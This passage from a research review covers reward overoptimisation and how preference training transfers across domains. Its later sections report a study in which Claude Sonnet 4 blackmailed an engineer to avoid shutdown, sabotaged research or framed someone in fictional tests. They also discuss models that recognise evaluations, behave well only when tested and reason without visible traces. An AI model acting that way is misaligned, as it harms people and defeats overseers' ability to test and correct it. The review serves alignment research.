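The two sets of results are also hard to reconcile. If there were similar numbers of positive and negative words, getting this many signs right should give Pythia-160m a tau above 0.3, even if the order within each group were random. The two measures may have been calculated on different words, or one sign may have been much more common.

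Marks and colleagues also removed features GPT-4 had identified as related to the task. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 for Pythia-160m and from 2.07 to 1.96 for Pythia-70m, but stayed at 1.43 for GPT-Neo. Some of these features evidently matter, but most of the behaviour remains without them. The probe was more accurate on words the policy generated often, which suggests that the models learn little in training about words they rarely generate. These results are weak evidence that the models learned a coarser version of the reward, because a poor probe would produce much the same numbers.

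### Holding the policy back

The usual defence is a KL penalty, which limits how far a policy moves but doesn't stop it from moving towards the reward's errors. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the true reward at a given KL didn't measurably change. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

The KL penalty is least effective when a few of the reward model's errors are enormous. Suppose the reference policy writes some text once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 10,000 points. A policy that writes it 1% of the time gains 100 points on average, while its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.08 nats. Limiting the range of the scores, as Marks and colleagues did, rules out this extreme case.

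No single KL value is safe for every task. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions fell from 50% to 33% accuracy on 84 held-out questions between training steps 15 and 45, while its learned reward rose. The logged KL was still only about 0.007. That may be a per-token average, which would put a 500-token answer 3.6 nats from the reference policy and make the drop in accuracy less surprising. The drop also appeared in a larger test of 320 questions, where the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly and only four right that it had previously missed.

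Early stopping works if researchers know when to stop. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, finds the point where the true reward peaks for best-of-N and related methods, but it needs a sample of true rewards, which is readily available in a sentiment task. A more informative test would be to choose the stopping point on book reviews and check whether it is still near the peak on kitchen reviews.

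The amount of training data may also give a rough guide to how much true reward a policy can gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter judge. The highest true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels. If the relationship were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 labels would raise the best achievable gain by only about 40%.

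Aouad and colleagues' theory implies that the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of labels, so ten times as many labels would justify raising it by about 2.3 nats. The exact law is uncertain because, for the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted the peak rewards almost as well as the square root of a logarithm. They also selected and reweighted samples instead of training policies, and PPO typically needs more KL than best-of-N for the same gain.

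### Repairing the reward model

Stopping at the peak doesn't make the peak higher. That requires a better reward model, and the most direct way to get one is to label the policy's own outputs, because this corrects the reward model's scores on texts that the policy has started to exploit. Under Gao and colleagues' PPO formula, splitting training into k equal stages with a new reward model for each adds b × d × log k to the true reward. At the original peak, four stages would multiply the gain in true reward by 2.4.

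That estimate is probably too optimistic. It assumes a and b stay the same at every stage, and it relies on the formula at short distances, where the researchers doubt it. Fresh labels also made no visible difference to sentiment in the 2019 fiction experiment. Pang and colleagues consider repeated labelling effective but note that its cost may limit how often researchers can do it. Ackermann and colleagues avoid that cost by reweighting the old pairs, but this can't supply labels for texts not in those pairs.

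Another approach is to train several reward models and accept a text only if they all score it highly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studies this in Gao and colleagues' set-up. An ensemble should help most with missing examples, where the training data don't determine how each model scores a text. Pang and colleagues' reward model accepted 65.9% of invalid grids with unfamiliar endings. If five models made such mistakes independently, all five would accept only 12% of these grids. But models trained on the same mislabelled grids would all learn to accept those ending in 7, so their agreement would be little evidence that a grid was valid. A later paper that Aouad and colleagues cite states in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

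Researchers can also train the reward model to ignore misleading features. Srivastava and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers so that one real quality, such as accuracy, got better or worse. They also paired answers with an unrelated question and labelled them as tied, so that length or style alone couldn't earn a higher score. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by up to 5.4%. The method depends on the language model identifying the right qualities and changing little else. For sentiment, a similar dataset could include sad texts about weddings and cheerful texts about funerals.

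In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid having to name the misleading features. Their reward model splits its internal representation of a text in two and computes the reward from only one part. An adversarial network is trained to predict the preferences from the other part, and training removes whatever information helps it do so. Yang and colleagues report better results on mathematics and dialogue, with less sensitivity to length and flattery.

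It is less clear how the method could handle a misleading feature that predicts the labels perfectly. If every wedding in the training pairs is happy, "wedding" helps predict the preferences, so training is likely to keep it in the part that determines the reward. Preventing this requires some examples of unhappy weddings. In a sentiment task, researchers can add a known number of them to the training pairs and measure how far the turning point moves.

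## Do the findings carry over to harder preferences and larger alignment problems?

On present evidence, only some of the findings carry over. Researchers have also moved preference-trained models between domains when the goal is harder to define than positive sentiment, such as a good summary or a helpful answer. Ordinary text from the new domain can help there too, sometimes much more than it does with sentiment. But reward models lose accuracy on unfamiliar datasets even when their training labels are correct, and strong ones do poorly when the standard for a good response changes from prompt to prompt. Large models may also infer that they are being tested, a problem that the sentiment experiments didn't have.

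### From Reddit posts to news, and from engineering to cooking

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made the broadest comparison of training methods in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained policies on one domain's preferences using PPO, DPO, GRPO, KTO and ORPO, then tested them in another domain. GRPO resembles PPO but scores each text against the average for a group of texts with the same prompt. KTO learns from single texts marked good or bad. ORPO trains the policy to imitate the preferred text and penalises the rejected one, without using a reference policy.

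In one test, the policies learned from summaries of Reddit posts and then summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. In the other, they learned from answers on a Reddit engineering forum and then answered questions from a Reddit cooking forum. A language model, GPT-5-nano, compared each policy's text with a human-written one from the dataset, shown in random order, and chose the better one. The win rate is the share of comparisons the policy won.

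No run used human preference labels from the new domain, but some used *pseudo-labels*. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, summarised each news article, and the researchers paired its summary with the human-written one and marked the model's as preferred.

The table gives win rates for policies built on Llama-3.1-8B. In the middle columns, the policy first imitated human summaries from both domains and then trained on Reddit preferences. The last two columns use pseudo-labelled news data throughout. The first row gives results after imitation alone.

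| Method | Reddit preferences: Reddit | Reddit preferences: news | Pseudo-labels: Reddit | Pseudo-labels: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 61.6% | 57.3% | 95.7% | 83.4% |
| DPO | 87.7% | 68.5% | 95.8% | 78.5% |
| KTO | 60.9% | 55.4% | 95.4% | 83.0% |
| ORPO | 60.8% | 57.0% | 96.8% | 82.4% |
| PPO | 62.5% | 58.1% | 71.9% | 61.4% |
| GRPO | 67.9% | 60.7% | 87.2% | 80.2% |

Training on news text mattered more than the choice of method. A policy that had imitated only Reddit summaries won 36.1% of comparisons on news, and adding news summaries raised this to 57.3%. Training on the Reddit preferences then added at most about 11 points with any of the five methods. Unlabelled text from the target domain also helped with sentiment, but it gave UDALM a gain of only 1.8 points over plain BERT. Book and kitchen reviews have much the same form, while a news summary follows conventions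 that a Reddit summary doesn't.

Pseudo-labels raised the news win rate to as much as 83.4%, but that figure came from a policy trained only to imitate the larger model's summaries, without preference training. It is also unclear how much better the summaries were. The larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, never compared two summaries, because its own was always labelled better than the human-written one. GPT-5-nano then judged whether the policy's text was better than a human-written one. A policy could therefore do well by sounding like Llama-3.3-70B, if GPT-5-nano favours that style, and a reward model could learn the pseudo-labels perfectly by detecting which text a person wrote. A tenth of the pseudo-labelled data worked about as well as all of it, as one would expect if the policy was mostly learning a style. Karouzos and colleagues accept that automated judges can favour particular styles,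 and they did no large-scale human evaluation.

The policies trained on pseudo-labels also became repetitive. The researchers sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and measured semantic diversity, which is 1 minus the average similarity between the summaries' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning). Diversity was 0.30 after training to imitate summaries from both domains, and 0.06 to 0.07 after most kinds of pseudo-label training. Repetitiveness may do little harm in summarisation, since faithful summaries of one article should resemble each other, but it would be a serious fault in a policy that continues stories.

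Some of the paper's conclusions about individual methods look weakly supported. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that PPO generalises well, based on a Llama policy that was trained with it only on Reddit data and won 59.7% of comparisons on news and 44.3% on Reddit. With the other base model, OLMo-3-7B, the same training gave 41.7% on news and 48.2% on Reddit. They also describe a collapse on Reddit when PPO used pseudo-labels, citing a win rate of 31.9%. The paper's table gives 71.9% for what appears to be the same run, so the reported collapse may be the result of a misprint.

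In the cooking test, no policy's win rates on engineering and cooking differed by more than 8.3 points, but a small gap isn't evidence of transfer if training barely changed the win rate on cooking. Before any training, Llama won 54.6% of comparisons on engineering and 61.4% on cooking. DPO on engineering preferences raised the engineering figure to 60.7% in one run and 64.0% in another, while the cooking figure stayed between 61% and 62%.

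The judge may also have missed a decline in the quality of the answers. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, a policy trained on engineering preferences explained that the vegetables soak up fat and prevent smoke and fires. The judge often rated such answers as helpful, but a cook might have wanted to know about the gravy. Jia's experiment on Reddit answers also used a language model as the judge, so the same doubt applies there.

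### What a change of dataset costs a reward model

A policy's win rate depends on the reward, the training algorithm and the judge. Le and colleagues, whose mixed results on helpfulness appeared in the first section, tested reward models separately from any policy. They studied *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. This setup imitates a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves.

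The researchers used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and split each dataset's training pairs in half. A small model of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters learned from the original labels on one half and then labelled the other. A large model with 8 billion parameters then learned from the small model's labels. They tested each large model on the dataset it had learned from and on the other two in the same group.

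On unfamiliar datasets, ordinary weak-to-strong training left the large models an average of 6.37 points below the ceiling that the researchers set with the original labels. Weak supervision accounted for only 1.15 of those points. The other 5.22 remained when a large model learned from the original labels in the source dataset, so better labelling there wouldn't have recovered them. This 5.22-point loss falls between the losses that a sentiment model trained on Amazon reviews showed on film reviews and on tweets, although the measures differ.

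Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on one dataset pulls a model's internal representations towards that dataset's peculiarities. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning and adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = preference loss + λ × ( D(y₁) + D(y₂) ).

D(y) is the average squared difference between the two models' internal states at the last layer, taken over the tokens of response y. The penalty resembles the KL penalty on a policy, but it restricts the model's representations instead of its output. The model can still learn which features the judge prefers, as long as it doesn't distort those features much.

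The table shows how many percentage points an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained over its small teacher after learning from HelpSteer3. L2-SP is an older method that keeps the model's weights, rather than its internal states, close to their starting values.

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weak-to-strong | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
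| L2-SP | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| ANCHOR | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Every method that constrained the model improved its transfer in this setting. This fits the earlier evidence from the sentiment experiments that much of the transfer comes from pretraining.

The results elsewhere are less impressive. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but many of those comparisons count the same result twice, because two of the metrics, the gain on a new dataset and that gain minus any loss on the source dataset, are equal whenever there is no loss. Weaker penalties did better throughout the range of λ that the researchers tried, and since they judged this partly on the new datasets, target labels may have influenced their choice of setting. The large Qwen model that fell 2.61 points behind its teacher on Anthropic Helpful was anchored. Without anchoring, it was only 0.04 points behind.

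*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces DIAL, which trains a reward model on source preferences while reducing the distance between its representations of source and target text. When the source and target were in different languages, DIAL raised accuracy from about 62% to 66%. DIAL resembles the adversarial training that made BERT slightly worse at classifying reviews from a new domain. If Tran and colleagues are right that matching representations helps only models that know little about the new domain, a method can fail on sentiment because the task is too easy and still be useful for harder preferences.

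### When the prompt sets the standard

A sentiment reward model can nearly ignore the prompt, because a warm greeting is happier than a snarl whether the scene is a police station or a kitchen. But a chatbot's best answer depends on who is asking and for what purpose. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,097 items to test whether reward models take this into account.

For each item, language models wrote four responses to the same request, which varied in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a prompt for each response that only that response was meant to suit. In an item about the meaning of "armed robbery", the short, formal response suits a prompt that asks for a precise legal definition, but not one that asks for an explanation to use with teenagers at a community safety workshop.

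Under this design, a reward model can't improve its accuracy by recognising which responses are better in general. If one prompt favours response A and another favours response B, a model that scores responses without using the prompt gets exactly one of the two comparisons right. Its pairwise accuracy is therefore 50%, and it picks the right response out of four 25% of the time.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and scoring methods. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 had the best pairwise accuracy, at 69.97%. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that ranked all four responses at once, had the best accuracy when choosing among four responses, at 49.27%. Qwen3-235B gave the same ranking for three paraphrases of a prompt 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the Skywork model.

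The 49% accuracy on sets of four and the 70% accuracy on pairs mostly reflect the same weakness in identifying which response the prompt calls for. Zhou and Li treat choosing among four as a separate difficulty, but if a reward model's errors were independent and normally distributed, 70% accuracy on pairs would give about 47% on sets of four.

DPO's implicit reward did worse than an explicit reward model, as it had in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024). A Llama-based reward model from the Tülu 3 family ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, while a DPO policy from the same family ranked 55.4% correctly, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The two share a base model but may not have been trained on the same preference data.

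The 70% is not a general score for reward models, because language models wrote all the responses and the tailored prompts, and the researchers manually checked a fifth of the items. Careful readers might disagree with some of the intended answers. Still, the contrast with sentiment is large. Jia's policy reached 86% on a kind of review for which it had no preference labels, and ordinary classifiers do even better on clear-cut reviews, because what counts as positive hardly changes.

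### Why study a simple task at all?

The harder tests are harder to interpret, which is a good argument for the simple one. The pseudo-label result could mean that the policies wrote better summaries, that they copied a style, or that the judge happened to like that style. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. In a sentiment task where a fixed classifier defines the goal, researchers could score the generated texts directly and know whether the true reward had risen.

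Sentiment experiments can also isolate a cause, for example by switching from prompts about books to prompts about kettles while keeping the same judge and the same model to write the continuations. Le and colleagues, who switched between whole datasets, say they can't establish that representation drift is the only reason for the failures.

Smaller experiments are also cheaper to repeat. In the summary experiments, Llama won 56.4% of comparisons on news when it imitated news summaries first and Reddit summaries second, but 35.2% in the opposite order, although it had then seen news summaries most recently. This 21-point difference would matter a great deal if it is real, but Karouzos and colleagues give no range over random seeds. With small models and a free judge, a university group could run each order twenty times.

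Overoptimisation can happen in a three-line example as well as in a chatbot, because it follows from the formula for the best policy, which doesn't include the number of parameters. A researcher who can't predict when the true reward will start to fall in a task where that reward is known has little basis for predicting it when the reward is unknown.

Recent work on automated research gives some evidence that, on measurable tasks, a fix found by optimising a score on a smaller model can carry over to a larger one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery, as scored by public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark held out from the search, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat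 the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, deception and flattery are themselves alignment failures, unlike gloomy film reviews, and Chen and colleagues distinguish the faults they studied from problems where no benchmark can show whether a fix has worked.

### What sentiment leaves out

The opposing argument is that sentiment lacks the features that make alignment hard. Sentiment has roughly one dimension, while a reward model for helpfulness has to weigh accuracy against brevity and caution against frankness, with weights that depend on the request. *RMGAP* suggests that reward models are bad at adjusting these weights to the request, and an experiment with the same goal for every prompt can't reveal that weakness.

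Pretrained models also represent sentiment before reward training starts, so transfer looks easier than it would be for a goal that pretraining hadn't captured. This could also make some remedies look better than they are. For example, keeping a model close to its pretrained state works well when it already has the right features, but would make learning harder if it needed new ones.

Perhaps more important, people can judge sentiment equally well in every domain. A reader who knows nothing about cooking can tell that a review of a fryer is negative. Supervisors of advanced AI, by contrast, may be able to check only simple work and have to hope that the system applies the same standard to the rest. Clymer and colleagues studied this problem in *Generalization Analogies* (2023). They built 69 shifts between kinds of task, some of them from easy questions to hard ones, and made the 15 most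 difficult into a benchmark called GENIES. Reward models trained to recognise good instruction-following often learned to favour text that resembled ordinary internet writing. The error was invisible on the training tasks, where responses that followed instructions also resembled such writing. Newer models may do better.

Sentiment experiments could imitate part of this by hiding the classifier's labels for difficult texts, such as sarcastic ones, but they would still test only a small step from the training data. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates the difference between small and large steps with a network that recognises forks. Testing it on a new fork of a familiar design, seen from familiar angles, is technically a test outside the training data. A wooden fork with two tines, viewed against the light from below a transparent table, is much further from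 that data. The post puts most evaluations in the first group and compares the second to training a chatbot and hoping that its good behaviour will extend to running the world. By that standard, moving from books to kitchen goods belongs in the first group.

The last objection is that evidence from GPT-2 can't show how a policy will behave if it knows how developers test it. GPT-2 exploits a reward model's mistakes because training reinforces whatever scored well. It doesn't know that a classifier is scoring it, and it has no aim that hiding something from the classifier would serve. A more capable model may know how developers test it, and could in principle behave well for that reason alone.

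Between the two positions, a sensible first guess is that failures on sentiment carry over to harder preferences and successes don't, since a method that can't cope with a simple, familiar and easily judged goal seems unlikely to cope with a harder one. DIAL's results give reason not to treat this as a rule.

### What made alignment training generalise in Claude

Anthropic's work on its Claude models gives some direct evidence about larger systems. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to correct a fault in Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. In fictional dilemmas, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a competitor's research or framed someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time, averaged over three tests. The researchers then trained copies of the model on different kinds of conversation.

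| Additional training | Amount of text | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which Claude behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which Claude also reasons about its values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
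| The same advice, without a final rewriting step | | 19% |

In the second row, the rate fell by only seven points, which is surprising because every example showed Claude refusing to do almost exactly what the test would tempt it to do. The examples in the next row led to the same actions, but Claude's responses were more likely to discuss why the alternative was wrong.

In the advice conversations, the user has the dilemma and Claude only has to give good advice, so this training is further from the test than the other kinds. It reached about the same rate as the largest set of similar dilemmas with a twenty-eighth of the text. On its own, that seems to contradict the pattern for sentiment, where classifiers usually did better when the training reviews resembled the test reviews. The last row shows the result without the final step of preparing the advice data, in which Claude rewrote each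 response to follow its *constitution*, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the advice did slightly worse than the ordinary examples of good behaviour, which suggests that the content of the responses mattered more than how closely the situations matched.

Training on similar dilemmas nearly eliminated the behaviour in the original tests but did not reduce misalignment on a broader set of automated audits. The model trained on advice did best on those audits overall. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test can make things worse in one respect, because it removes the warning sign and leaves much of the problem. The same thing happened on a small scale when reward models improved on HelpSteer3 and fell behind on Anthropic Helpful.

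The researchers also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, without any conversational examples of the desired behaviour. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. These results are encouraging, but they come from one company's models, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why the documents work.

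The sentiment task has no obvious counterpart to this, since a GPT-2 policy receives a score and could hardly use an explanation of why cheerful endings are better. But the Claude experiments used a similar method to the smaller ones. The team chose a measurable fault, kept some tests out of training, changed one part of the data at a time and looked at what carried over.

Related work shows that the final training examples may do little by themselves to determine which values a model learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on synthetic documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on the earlier documents. Preference pairs about books may likewise fit several rules that would rank texts about kitchens differently, and what the model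 learned beforehand helps determine which rule it adopts.

Anthropic's researchers don't regard the problem as solved. In December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations. The two accounts are compatible, because *Teaching Claude Why* describes methods that worked on a particular fault and a set of audits, while Lindsey describes how often such efforts fall short.

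### A test that the model can recognise

In all the transfer experiments so far, researchers could measure the policy's behaviour in the new domain by sampling its outputs there. This assumes the policy behaves the same way during the test as it does elsewhere. The assumption is safe for a small sentiment model, because the opening of a film review is the same input whether a tester or someone else supplies it.

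It is less safe for current models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every case that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently, but if it does, the effect on the test can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 95 tests out of 100, the testers will see misbehaviour in 0.5% of tests and underestimate the real rate by a factor of twenty. More tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. In the terms used for sentiment, tests and real use are then two domains, and researchers can collect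 labels only in tests.

Even telling whether a model suspects a test is getting harder. One way to tell is to read the reasoning it writes before answering. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a model could notice a test and leave no sign of it in the text. Lindsey's team is therefore putting more effort into methods that inspect a model's internal activations directly. Researchers used the same general approach to find a sentiment direction in much smaller models, but there they could check it against labelled reviews, and they have no such labels for a suspicion the model never writes down.
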